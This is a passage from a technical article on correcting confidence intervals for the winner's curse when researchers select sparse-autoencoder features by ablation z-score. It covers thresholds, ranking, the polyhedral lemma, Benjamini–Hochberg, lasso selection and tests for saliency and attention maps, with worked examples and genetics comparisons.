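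The interval has the right coverage because, at the true $\theta$, $S$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the draws in which the feature passes. The interval contains the true $\theta$ exactly when $S$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975, which happens in 95% of those draws. This holds for every $\theta$, including the true effect of 2 standard errors that the textbook interval always missed, provided that the estimate is normally distributed as far out as the threshold.

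With $c = 4$, the calculation gives the following results, all in standard errors.

| Observed z-score | Textbook interval | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Median-unbiased estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.2 to 6.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −14.3 to 5.7 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 | −3.0 to 6.3 |
| 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| 6.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 5.94 | 5.97 | 3.6 to 8.0 |

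The correction changes little for the stronger of the two features in the running example. Its estimate moves from 0.150 to 0.148 nats, and its interval from 0.101–0.199 to 0.091–0.199. For the weaker feature, the estimate moves from 0.105 to −0.015 nats, and the interval now runs from −0.357 to 0.141. The researcher can no longer say that ablating this feature lowers the log-probability of the right answer. The table's two estimates for this feature, −0.6 and 0.9 standard errors, are further apart than those at any other z-score, which is another sign that the data constrain its effect only weakly.

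A conditional test leads to the same conclusion. Among features with no effect that pass the threshold, 42% score 4.2 or higher, and about 3 in 100,000 score 6.0 or higher. The conditional interval lies entirely above zero only when the z-score exceeds 4.80, or 0.120 nats, so a researcher who finds a feature using a threshold of 4 effectively needs a score above 4.80 to claim a positive effect.

If she only needs to show that an effect is at least a certain size, she can put the whole 5% error into one tail and solve $S(\theta) = 0.05$. For the feature at 6.0, the resulting lower bound is 4.06 standard errors, or 0.10 nats.

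### The top-ranked feature and the top $k$

Suppose the researcher had reported only the feature with the largest z-score. To be reported, that feature had to exceed the highest z-score among the other features rather than a fixed threshold. The distribution of that highest score depends on the true effects of all the other features, which she doesn't know.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the standard solution, which is to condition on the runner-up's score as well as the winner's identity. If the estimates are independent and the runner-up scored $l$, the winner's z-score follows a normal distribution truncated to values above $l$, and the calculation above applies with $l$ in place of $c$. Overall coverage is still 95%, because it is 95% for every possible runner-up score.

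In the running example, the winner scored 6.0 and the runner-up 4.2. The runner-up's score is the truncation point, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 5.90, and the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.0. If the runner-up had scored 5.8 and the winner still 6.0, the estimate would drop to 1.2 and the interval would run from −12.5 to 7.5. We get these figures by shifting the table's row for an observed score of 4.2 up by 1.8, which works because the correction depends only on the distance between the observed score and the truncation point.

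This interval comes from *Inference on Winners* (2024), by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. Their motivating case was a trial of several policy programmes, after which a government adopts the one with the best result and wants to know how well it will really do. The interval has since become a benchmark. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026), for example, compares its coverage and width with those of three other conditional intervals for the largest of $m$ normal estimates.

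Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also proposed a hybrid interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it as using the conditional interval where the signal is strong and otherwise using an interval that holds for all candidates at once. The hybrid avoids the extreme widths, but it guarantees only unconditional coverage. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), it also stays slightly wider than the ordinary interval even when the winner is obvious, because it divides the permitted 5% error between its two components.

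A top-$k$ list works in much the same way when the estimates are independent. A feature stays on the list as long as it scores higher than every feature off the list, so each member's truncation point is the score ranked $k+1$. If the researcher had asked for the top two and the third feature had scored 3.9, the interval for the feature at 4.2 would run from −8.2 to 5.8. She should condition only on which features are on the list. If she also conditions on their exact order, each feature except the first is truncated from above by the score ranked just ahead of it, and the intervals become wider for no benefit.

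### Correlated features and the polyhedral lemma

When features are selected by a plain threshold, correlations from sharing the same 400 prompts don't affect the interval for a single feature. Whether a feature passes depends only on its own z-score, so the z-score of a feature that passes still follows a normal distribution truncated below 4. The correlations do matter when features are selected by rank, because ranking compares features with each other.

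The polyhedral lemma handles this case. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) proved it in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* for normal estimates with any known covariance. The lemma is named for the shape of the selection event, which is a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) defined by linear inequalities in the space of all possible estimates. The lemma reduces that region to a pair of limits on the one estimate of interest. Let $y$ be the vector of all 16,384 z-scores and $j$ the top-ranked feature.

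1. Write the selection event as a list of linear inequalities, $Ay \le b$. "Feature $j$ ranks first" is the list $y_k - y_j \le 0$ for every other feature $k$.
2. Split every estimate into a part that moves with $y_j$ and a remainder, $y_k = \rho_k y_j + w_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the two estimates. The remainder $w_k$ is uncorrelated with $y_j$, and for normal variables this makes it independent of $y_j$.
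3. Hold the remainders at their observed values and substitute. Each inequality now involves only $y_j$. In a ranking, $y_k - y_j \le 0$ becomes $(1-\rho_k)\,y_j \ge w_k$.
4. Solve each inequality for $y_j$. Some give a lower limit and others, depending on the sign of the coefficient, an upper limit. Call the largest lower limit $V^-$ and the smallest upper limit $V^+$.
5. Given the selection event and the remainders, $y_j$ follows a normal distribution truncated to the range from $V^-$ to $V^+$. Find the interval by inverting its tail probability, as for a threshold.

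For the top-ranked feature there is no upper limit, and the lower limit is

$$V^- = \max_{k \ne j} \frac{y_k - \rho_k\,y_j}{1-\rho_k}.$$

When all correlations are zero, the truncation point is the runner-up's score. In general, the distance from the winner's score to its truncation point is the smallest value of $(y_j - y_k)/(1-\rho_k)$. A positive correlation increases this distance for a given pair of features, because a lead of the same size is then less likely to be luck. In the example above with scores of 6.0 and 5.8, a correlation of 0.5 would double the distance from 0.2 to 0.4 and shrink the interval from [−12.5, 7.5] to [−3.3, 7.7].

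Negative correlations raise the limit, and the feature that sets it need not be the runner-up. A feature that scored 4.2 and has a correlation of −0.5 with the winner gives a limit of 4.8. The researcher therefore has to check all the other features, but she needs only the winner's correlation with each, which she can estimate from the saved table of effects by feature and prompt. The lemma assumes these correlations are known, although with 400 prompts each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05.

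Two variations add an upper limit. If she ranks features by raw effect in nats and their standard errors differ, the coefficient in step 2 is the covariance divided by the winner's variance. This ratio can exceed 1 for a noisier, strongly correlated rival. Raising the winner's estimate would then raise the rival's faster, until the rival overtook it. In a top-$k$ list of correlated features, raising one member's estimate can likewise move a feature outside the list above another member.

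Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, developed the same lemma at about the same time and released an R package for it, selectiveInference. Both groups studied regression, where a procedure such as the lasso picks a few predictors out of many. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the lasso chose four predictors of diabetes progression. The adjusted intervals for the strong predictors almost matched the ordinary ones, but one predictor that had looked significant no longer did.

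### The record in genetics

Geneticists were using conditional likelihoods by 2007. A genome-wide association study tests a million or more genetic variants for a link with a disease or trait and reports those with a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a z-score beyond ±5.45. Zöllner and Pritchard, Zhong and Prentice, and Ghosh, Zou and Wright all published corrections that divide the likelihood by the chance of reaching such a threshold. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* was an early application. Without a correction, inflated effects would have overstated how much a typical variant contributes. The method is still used, for example in *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes*, which estimates each variant's effect by conditional maximum likelihood and bases the interval on a large-sample approximation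 instead of the exact tail probability.

Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, tested these corrections in a way that no one seems to have tried on SAE features. They used data on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and split the participants for each trait into random halves of about 166,000 people. In one half, they found the genetic variants significantly associated with the trait and corrected their estimated effects. They then compared the corrected effects with the estimates from the other half. They also repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave two tests per trait and six in total.

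| Trait | Variants passing | Mean squared error, no correction (× 1,000) | Mean squared error, conditional maximum likelihood (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 6,908 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Body mass index | 7,951 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 31 | 6.41 | 8.11 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 76 | 3.58 | 2.17 |
| Height | 70,020 | 1.42 | 4.57 |
| Height | 70,634 | 2.06 | 4.08 |

In five of the six tests, the correction gave worse estimates than no correction. The diabetes results are weaker evidence than the height results. Neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, and after Forde and colleagues removed the duplicates, only two independent variants remained in one diabetes test and four in the other. The correction also did worse than no correction in simulations with a million variants, especially with samples of 300,000 people. Forde and colleagues attribute the poor performance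 to extra variance and to overcorrection of estimates close to the threshold.

The feature at 4.2 shows how this happens. The conditional likelihood moves its estimate down by nearly five standard errors, which is right if most features that land there have no effect, but far too much if most have an effect of 3 or 4. Height is an example of the second case. Tens of thousands of variants passed the threshold, and about a third of them had *larger* estimates in the other half of the data, so only a mild correction was needed. With a looser threshold of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which lets in many more weak or null variants, the same correction improved on the raw estimates in all six tests.

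The conditional likelihood cannot distinguish these situations because it uses only one variant at a time. Other methods in the comparison used the distribution of effects across all variants, and most of them had lower squared error at the strict threshold. The comparison did not test whether 95% of the conditional intervals contained the true effect, which is the property the conditional method is designed to guarantee. For a researcher with a feature dictionary, this means that a conditional point estimate near the threshold can be less accurate than the inflated estimate it replaces, even if the interval around it is calibrated.

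### Why the intervals can be so wide

The interval for the feature at 4.2 is about 20 standard errors long, five times the length of the textbook one. Its length follows from how the truncated normal behaves close to its edge. When $\theta$ lies far below $c$, the excess $X - c$ of a passing feature is approximately exponential with rate $c - \theta$, so for an observed excess $\delta$,

$$S(\theta) \approx e^{-(c-\theta)\,\delta}.$$

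Setting this equal to 0.025 and 0.975 gives interval endpoints of about $c - 3.69/\delta$ and $c - 0.025/\delta$. The interval is therefore about $3.66/\delta$ long, so halving the distance to the threshold doubles its length. Lee and colleagues suggested that an observation about half a standard error from the edge gives an interval comparable to the ordinary one. That looks optimistic for the running example, where the interval is still more than twice as long as the ordinary one at 4.5 and one and a half times as long at 5.0.

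Kivaranovic and Leeb (2019) prove in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that the average length of the conditional interval is infinite exactly when the truncation set, the set of values that the selection event allows for the estimate, is bounded above or bounded below. A threshold of 4 allows only values from 4 upwards, so its truncation set is bounded below, as is the set for ranking first. Near the edge of the set, the interval's length grows like $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the estimate's distance from the edge, and the density of $\delta$ does not fall to zero there. The average therefore includes the integral of $1/\delta$ down to zero, which is infinite. If the set is unbounded in both directions, as when a rule reports strong effects of either sign, the interval's length is bounded.

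Most intervals can be short even when the average length is infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb show that the longest 1 in 1,000 intervals are about ten times as long as the longest 1 in 100, and these rare cases make the average infinite. Their frequency depends on the true effect. For features that pass the threshold of 4, the table gives the share with an interval at least as long as that of the feature at 4.2. The last column is explained below.

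| True effect (standard errors) | Share of passing draws with an interval of about 20 standard errors or more | Information left after selection, in prompts (out of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 19 |
| 2 | 39% | 46 |
| 4 | 16% | 145 |
| 6 | 1% | 355 |

For a top-ranked feature, part of the interval's width comes from conditioning on more than the selection. The polyhedral lemma holds the remainders of all the other estimates fixed, which reduces a 16,384-dimensional problem to one dimension. *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests* (2017), which applied the lemma to genetic variants chosen in groups, warned about this extra conditioning. Kivaranovic and Leeb note that intervals that condition only on which feature ranked first can be much shorter, but computing them requires working with a truncated distribution in all the dimensions at once. Their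 later paper, *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020), showed that the length becomes bounded if the search uses only part of the data or adds random noise to the estimates.

The interval's position can also be strange. Dzemski and colleagues proved that as the z-score falls towards the threshold, both ends of the interval go to minus infinity. With a threshold of 1.64, a feature with a z-score between 1.64 and 1.66 has a 95% interval entirely below zero, so a feature selected as significantly positive is then measured as significantly negative. With the threshold of 4, this happens for z-scores up to 4.006.

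### Is a very wide interval a defect?

One answer is that the interval is wide because selection has used up much of the evidence. Neufeld and colleagues measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine a parameter. For a feature that has passed a threshold, the fraction of information left about its effect is the variance of the truncated normal divided by the variance before selection. The last column of the table converts that fraction into a number of prompts. If the true effect is 6 standard errors, the 400 discovery prompts still provide as much information as 355 would without selection. If it is 2, they provide only as much as 46, because when the effect is this small, passing scores nearly always fall in the same narrow band above 4, whatever the exact effect. On this view, the textbook interval of 2.2 to 6.2 is the defective one, since it is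 calculated as if all 400 prompts were still available to measure the feature at 4.2.

This defence explains why the interval should be wide, but not why it should reach −14.3. A feature with a true effect of −14.3 standard errors would pass a threshold of 4 about once in $10^{74}$ draws of the prompts. Searching 16,384 features could easily turn up one with no effect, but the chance of turning up one with an effect of −14.3 would still be negligible. The conditional interval includes that value anyway because it uses only the distribution of the score given that the feature passed. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the total information in the data is the information in the selection itself plus the average information that remains after it, and conditioning discards the first part.

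So the width correctly reflects the information left after selection, but the 400 prompts provide more information about the feature than that. The discarded information matters little for strong features, but for features close to the threshold it is often most of the information available. A researcher who needs only unconditional coverage can recover some of it with the hybrid interval, while one who needs conditional coverage has to accept the long lower tail. The upper end is useful in either case. At 4.2, the interval still rules out an effect above 0.141 nats.

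The intervals that lie wholly below zero result from how the equal-tailed interval divides its misses. Any 95% interval must miss the truth in 5% of draws, and the equal-tailed interval puts half of its misses in the draws where the feature only just passes the threshold. For a feature with no effect, those are the draws with a z-score between 4 and 4.006. An interval below zero in that range is one of these expected misses, or close to one, so it is not evidence that ablating the feature helps the model. The one-sided lower bound avoids the problem because all of its misses fall on very high scores.

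Dzemski and colleagues advise using conditional intervals only when the z-score is well above the threshold. Following this advice literally creates a new selection problem. Suppose the researcher drops every feature with a z-score between 4 and 4.5 and computes the other intervals with $c = 4$ as before. Among the features she still reports, the nominal 95% interval has 91% coverage for a true effect of 2 standard errors and 77% for a feature with no effect, because her real threshold is now 4.5. If she recomputes the intervals with $c = 4.5$, coverage returns to 95%, but the features just above 4.5 now have very wide intervals.

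She can avoid this by reporting every feature that passed and marking those near the threshold as uninformative, which Dzemski and colleagues also allow. An uninformative result amounts to an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which always contains the true value, so the coverage over everything she reports stays at 95% or above.

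## Selection rules that are not a single threshold but can be written down

When researchers select a feature by a single threshold or by top rank, its z-score must fall in one unbroken range, and the correction needs only the ends of that range. Researchers often instead accept strong effects of either sign, let the cutoff depend on how many features look promising, or filter the dictionary twice. The conditional likelihood still applies if they can work out every z-score at which the rule would have selected the same feature.

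### Sliding one estimate along a line

As in the polyhedral lemma, the researcher holds the remainders $w_k$, the parts of the other z-scores that do not move with the chosen feature's z-score $y_j$, at their observed values. She then replaces $y_j$ with a variable $t$:

$$y_j(t) = t, \qquad y_k(t) = w_k + \rho_k\,t.$$

Each value of $t$ gives a complete set of 16,384 z-scores, and the observed value of $y_j$ gives the actual ones. The researcher applies her rule at every $t$ and notes where it still chooses feature $j$. Call the set of those values $T$. If the rule is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, $T$ is a single interval. If the feature can qualify in more than one way, $T$ may consist of several separate intervals $(a_i, b_i)$, and the density of the observed z-score $x$ is

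$$f_T(x;\theta) = \frac{\varphi(x-\theta)}{\sum_i \big[\Phi(b_i-\theta)-\Phi(a_i-\theta)\big]}, \qquad x \in T.$$

The denominator is the probability that the z-score falls in $T$. The 95% confidence interval runs between the two values of $\theta$ at which the fraction of that probability lying at or above $x$ is 0.025 and 0.975.

### Effects of either sign

Suppose the researcher had reported every feature with a z-score of at least 4 in either direction. $T$ then has two parts, everything up to −4 and everything from 4 upwards. For a feature observed at 4.2, the share to calculate is

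$$\frac{1-\Phi(4.2-\theta)}{\big[1-\Phi(4-\theta)\big]+\Phi(-4-\theta)}.$$

At $\theta = -0.3$, a feature lands above 4.2 in 3.4 draws per million, above 4 in 8.5 and below −4 in 108. Of the draws that pass selection, the share above 4.2 is therefore 3.4/116.5, or 2.9%. This share is 2.5% at $\theta = -0.32$ and 97.5% at $\theta = 5.66$, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 5.7 standard errors, or −0.008 to 0.141 nats.

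She could also condition on the sign, treating the feature as one that passed on the positive side. $T$ then contains only the values from 4 upwards, and the interval is −14.3 to 5.7, as in the previous section.

| Observed z-score | Condition on passing with either sign | Condition on passing with a positive sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | −0.3 to 5.7 | −14.3 to 5.7 |
| 4.5 | −0.1 to 6.3 | −3.0 to 6.3 |
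| 5.0 | 1.1 to 6.9 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| 6.0 | 3.6 to 8.0 | 3.6 to 8.0 |

The difference is almost entirely in the lower ends of the weaker features' intervals. If a feature with a true effect of −1 passes the two-sided rule, it passes on the negative side in more than 99.9% of cases. A positive z-score is therefore strong evidence against a true effect of −1, and conditioning on the sign discards that evidence. The calculation can then use only how far the score is above 4, and a score of 4.2 does little to rule out a true effect of −1.

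Conditioning on more than the selection itself, called over-conditioning, does not damage coverage. If 95% of intervals contain the truth among the positive passes, and 95% do among the negative ones, then 95% do among all passes. Neufeld and colleagues prove this for any extra condition that also determines which feature the rule chose. Over-conditioning does lose the information in the extra condition, here the sign. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans*, reach the same conclusion for economists who report analyses they had not preregistered. An economist who can describe only the part of the selection event around her actual data still gets a valid interval, though a less precise one.

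The shorter interval is valid only if the rule was two-sided. In the running example, the researcher reports only features whose ablation lowers the log-probability, so she has to use the longer interval. A feature with a true effect of −1 would very rarely pass her rule, but whenever one did, the shorter interval would not contain −1.

A short interval near the cutoff can also mislead. As the z-score falls towards 4, the two-sided interval shrinks to about −0.4 to 0.4, a fifth of the length of the textbook interval. This does not show that the effect is tiny and precisely measured, because, as with the one-sided interval, many of the misses its coverage level permits occur in draws where a feature only just passes.

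### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule picks its cutoff from the data in order to limit the expected share of false discoveries, at a level $q$ that the researcher chooses. For a search for positive effects among $m$ features, let

$$c_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{kq}{m}\right).$$

The rule finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ features score $c_k$ or more, and reports those features. With 16,384 features and $q = 0.10$, the cutoff $c_k$ is 4.37 for one feature, 4.22 for two and 4.13 for three. If only the two features from the running example had high scores, the one at 6.0 would qualify and the one at 4.2 would narrowly fail. If a third feature scored 4.15, all three would qualify.

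A feature's selection therefore depends on the others, but the set $T$ is still simple when the estimates are independent. Suppose the rule reported $k$ features. A reported feature would stay in at any score above $c_k$ and drop out below it, because lowering its score cannot help a larger group qualify. $T is therefore every score from $c_k$ upwards, and the researcher can use the one-sided formula with $c_k$ as the cutoff. The interval for a feature with a score of 4.2 then depends heavily on how many other features the search found.

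| Features reported | Final cutoff | 95% interval for a feature at 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.13 | −47 to 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.84 | −6.2 to 5.9 |
| 100 | 3.23 | 0.1 to 6.1 |

When estimates are correlated, changing $t$ also changes the other features' z-scores, so the order of the features and the cutoff can change too. Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing*, work out $T$ for this case. Each z-score is a straight line in $t$, so the order changes only where two lines cross. Between neighbouring crossings the order is fixed and each feature has a known cutoff. Solving the linear inequalities there gives at most one interval, and $T$ is the union of these intervals.

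In their largest application, Dzemski and colleagues searched 371 mutual funds for those that beat the market. The lines for 371 funds cross at most 68,635 times, whereas those for 16,384 features could cross 134 million times. For a feature dictionary, it may be easier to apply the rule on a fine grid of values of $t$, since each check only requires sorting the z-scores.

Correlation also means that the researcher must choose whether to condition on the rule reporting exactly the same list of features or at least those features. Conditioning on the exact list is stricter because it excludes any $t$ at which an unreported feature would have joined the list, even if the feature of interest would have stayed on it.

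Conditioning on the exact list of significant effects can make an interval much wider, as Dzemski and colleagues show with data from an experiment on matched charitable donations. The experiment estimated 48 effects, and 12 were significant under the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg. One of the 12 had an ordinary estimate of 0.09 standard deviations. Its 90% interval ran from −1.04 to 0.11 when they conditioned on exactly those 12 effects being significant, and from −0.01 to 0.11 when they conditioned on at least those 12 being significant.

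Conditioning on the exact list of reported effects can even raise an estimate. In a smaller analysis of the same experiment, with a different testing rule, one estimate rose from 0.255 to 0.534 because a positively correlated outcome had just missed significance. When two estimates have positively correlated noise and one just misses significance, the noise probably lowered both. Conditioning instead on at least the reported effects gave 0.254.

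Dzemski and colleagues recommend conditioning on the exact list when the non-significant results affect how researchers interpret the significant ones. This would apply to a claim that one feature matters and its near-duplicate does not. For a plain list of strong features, the looser condition makes more sense. Dzemski and colleagues used the looser condition for the mutual funds, where the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule selected five. Adjusted for reporting five intervals at once, four of the intervals were 10–28% shorter than ordinary intervals adjusted for all 371 funds, and the fifth was 14% longer.

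### A filter before the ablation

Ablating every feature takes a lot of compute, so a researcher may first discard the features that seem unrelated to the task. For example, she compares each feature's average activation on task prompts and on control prompts, keeps the features whose contrast has a z-score of at least 3, ablates only those, and reports the ones with an ablation z-score of at least 4. Both cutoffs matter here. If both stages use the same prompts, their errors may be correlated, and a feature that passed the first stage by luck is then likely to have an inflated ablation effect as well.

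Let $a$ be the feature's contrast, $x$ its ablation z-score and $r > 0$ the correlation between the two estimates. Sliding the ablation score to $t$ moves the contrast to $a + r(t-x)$, which stays at or above 3 as long as $t \ge x - (a-3)/r$. The truncation point is therefore

$$\max\left(4,\; x-\frac{a-3}{r}\right).$$

Suppose the feature with an ablation score of 6.0 had a contrast of 3.1. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the truncation point is 5.8 instead of 4, and the interval widens from [3.6, 8.0] to [−12.5, 7.5]. With a correlation of 0.1, the truncation point is 5.0 and the interval is [2.1, 7.9]. If the estimates are independent, for instance because the filter used separate prompts, the filter does not affect the interval. A feature with a large ablation effect can therefore still have a very wide interval because it barely passed an earlier test.

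The calculation is harder if the filter keeps a fixed number of features, such as the 500 with the largest contrasts. Every contrast then changes with $t$, and $T$ can split into several intervals as the chosen feature enters and leaves the top 500. If the second stage also ranks features by ablation effect, changing $t$ may bring in a feature that the researcher never ablated, so she cannot tell whether it would have been selected. She can avoid this problem by conditioning on the exact list of 500 features, which is over-conditioning but keeps the interval valid.

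*Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2024) treats longer sequences of steps in the same way, conditioning on both the outliers a pipeline removes and the features it selects. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) also conditions on the cluster labels.

### Scores for groups of features

Some searches score features in groups, for example because several features respond to variants of one concept. Suppose the rule keeps any group of three whose squared z-scores sum to at least 25. A feature at 4.2 with partners at 2.0 and 2.5 is in a group with a total of 27.9. If the estimates are independent, the partners stay where they are, and the group passes as long as

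$$t^2 \ge 25 - 2.0^2 - 2.5^2 = 14.75.$$

$T$ is the set of all values at least 3.84 away from zero, and the interval for the feature runs from −0.2 to 5.9. If the partners had scored 3 and 4 instead, the group would have passed whatever the feature's own score was, so $T$ would be the whole line and the textbook interval of 2.2 to 6.2 would need no correction.

If the estimates are correlated, the other estimates in the group also change with $t$, but the group's total is still quadratic in $t$, so it crosses the cutoff at most twice. If the rule instead keeps the highest-scoring group, that group's quadratic must exceed every other group's, and the values of $t$ where it does can form several intervals.

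The researcher may also want to test whether any member of the group has a real effect. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) gives a version of the method that does this by varying the length of the group's vector of estimates while holding its direction fixed.

### The lasso over SAE features

Instead of testing features one at a time, a researcher can regress the model's output on all the activations together. For outputs $y$ and a matrix of activations $A$, the lasso minimises

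$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - A\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

and the penalty $\lambda$ sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The selected features are those with non-zero coefficients.

The signs matter here, as they did for the two-sided threshold. Kivaranovic and Leeb explain that the selected features and the signs of their coefficients together define a single polyhedron, so $T$ is one interval. The selected features alone define a union of polyhedra, one for each possible pattern of signs. Ten features have up to 1,024 patterns. Checking them all takes longer but can shorten the confidence intervals considerably.

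The interval is for an SAE feature's regression coefficient, which can be far larger than the effect of intervening on the feature, as happened with the linear probes of Guo and colleagues. The exact theory also treats the activations as fixed and assumes normal noise in the outputs. With SAE features, the randomness comes from the choice of prompts, which changes activations and outputs together, so the correction is at best a large-sample approximation.

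### What to save during the search

All of these corrections need the effect of every ablation on every prompt, because the correlations are calculated from those effects. Each also needs details that researchers often discard after the search.

| Rule | Also save |
|---|---|
| Either sign | Whether the search would have reported negative effects |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The level $q$ and the z-scores of all features, including the unreported ones |
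| Filter, then ablation | Every feature's contrast on every prompt, both cutoffs, and the list of survivors |
| Grouped scores | The groups, fixed before the search, and the effects of all their members |
| Lasso | The activations and outputs, the penalty and how it was set, and the signs of the coefficients |

Neufeld and colleagues note that this kind of correction is poorly suited to improvised, unrecorded exploration. If the researcher also read the features' top-activating texts and dropped some features that looked dull, she cannot say at which values of $t$ she would have dropped them.

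### Tracing the set automatically

Until recently, statisticians had to derive $T$ by hand for each new rule. Parametric programming finds it by running the rule repeatedly along the line.

1. Run the rule at some value of $t$ and record every comparison it makes, such as which of two scores was larger.
2. Work out how far $t$ can move in each direction before any of those comparisons changes. The rule's output is constant on that interval.
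3. Step just past the end of the interval, run the rule again, and continue until the intervals cover all plausible values of $t$.
4. Keep the intervals on which the output matches the observed one. Their union is $T$.

Stopping after step 2 would give a valid but over-conditioned result, because it conditions on every intermediate comparison coming out as it did. Different comparison outcomes can lead to the same final choice, and the full sweep includes them all.

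Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure in the AutoSI library, described in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*. The user writes the rule as ordinary array code, and the library represents every number in it as a ratio of two polynomials in $t$. The result of a comparison can change only where one of those polynomials crosses zero, so the library finds the roots numerically.

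Simple rules lead to polynomials of low degree. The lasso with a fixed penalty and ranking by correlation both give degree 1, and k-means clustering gives degree 2. Tuning the lasso penalty by cross-validation gives a higher degree. If the researcher divides the data into $K$ parts and compares penalties by their average $R^2$, each part contributes a ratio of two quadratics to the average, and comparing two penalties gives a polynomial of degree $4K$. With three parts the degree is 12, which no earlier exact method could handle.

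Katsuoka and colleagues tested AutoSI on selections from 20 candidate features, with 100 to 400 observations and 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. When no feature had an effect, the false positive rate of tests at the 5% level stayed at that level, whether they used all of $T$ or only the interval around the observed value. The uncorrected test rejected far too often.

The loss of power from over-conditioning was clearest on seven real datasets. With the cross-validated lasso, the test using all of $T$ found a significant association in 30–84% of trials, depending on the dataset. The test using only one interval found one in 2–8%, hardly more than chance would produce. A Bonferroni correction found one in 13–68%, even though it accounted for every possible subset of the candidate features.

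### Tests for saliency and attention maps

Miwa and colleagues applied the method to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's classification. They treated a brain scan as a true image plus normally distributed noise, and tested whether the marked region differed in average brightness from the same region of a healthy reference scan. An ordinary test is biased because the same scan is used both to choose the region and to test it. In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

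Finding $T$ required moving the whole scan along a line and determining where the network would mark the same region. This is feasible for networks built from piecewise-linear operations. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) lists linear layers, convolutions, max-pooling and the ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) among them. As the position $t$ along the line changes, each pixel's saliency follows a series of straight segments, and solving a linear equation gives the point where it crosses the cutoff.

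Early versions also conditioned on which linear piece of each activation function was in use, and later ones removed that condition through an exhaustive search. According to *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023), this search requires a lot of computation. *si4onnx* (2025), which describes a software package for such tests, adds that the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth and width.

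Transformers do not have this structure, because their attention weights come from a softmax, which uses exponentials. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, replaced the exact sweep with a grid. They chose each step based on how far every pixel's attention was from the cutoff and how fast it could change. The p-value becomes exact as the smallest step shrinks, if the bound on the rate of change is correct. They could not calculate that bound, so they estimated it, usually as ten times the local slope.

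On images of pure noise, their test kept its error rate within the nominal 5% for images of 64 to 4,096 pixels and for four sizes of network. The uncorrected test and a permutation test exceeded 5%. A Bonferroni correction stayed within 5% but detected real signals much less often. For one tumour-free brain scan, the correction raised the p-value from 0.000 to 0.801. The standard network had only eight layers, with 64 numbers per image patch. Shiraishi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their estimated limits hold for complex transformers.

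### What a large transformer rules out

Tracing a large language model in this way would be much harder. Besides softmax, such models use normalisation layers with square roots and often smooth activation functions, none of which is piecewise linear. AutoSI can handle products and ratios but not exponentials or square roots. There is also no obvious line along which to vary the input, since it is a sequence of discrete tokens rather than an image with normal noise. Even a successful test of this kind would address a different question, because the saliency and attention tests assess whether a region of one image is unusual, while a feature's effect size is an average over prompts.

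Most searches of a feature dictionary do not require tracing the network. The researcher has already run the model and saved a table of effects, and her rule only averages, sorts and compares the numbers in it. The correction requires those averages to be approximately normal, but it does not depend on how complicated the network is. The same is true for a table of gradient scores, although the interval is then for the average gradient score.

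The calculation requires new runs of the network when the search uses earlier results to choose the next ablation. A search that removes one component, measures the damage and then chooses the next component would take a different path at a different $t$. To follow that path, the researcher would need the effects of combinations of ablations that she never ran.

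## Selection rules that can only be rerun

Some searches have no set $T$ that a researcher could trace. For example, she may rank the features on 20 random halves of her prompts and keep those that reach the top 50 in at least 12 of the halves, or she may ask a language model which candidates look meaningful. The same feature with the same z-score can then be selected on one run but not the next. She can still compute a conditional interval if she knows how likely the search is to select the feature at each z-score, which she can estimate by rerunning the search.

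### The general conditional density

As before, hold the remainders of all the other estimates at their observed values and let the feature's own z-score vary. Let $\pi(t)$ be the selection probability, the chance that the search picks the feature when its z-score is $t$. The density of the z-score $x$ of a feature that the search has picked is then

$$f(x;\theta) = \frac{\varphi(x-\theta)\,\pi(x)}{\int \varphi(t-\theta)\,\pi(t)\,dt}.$$

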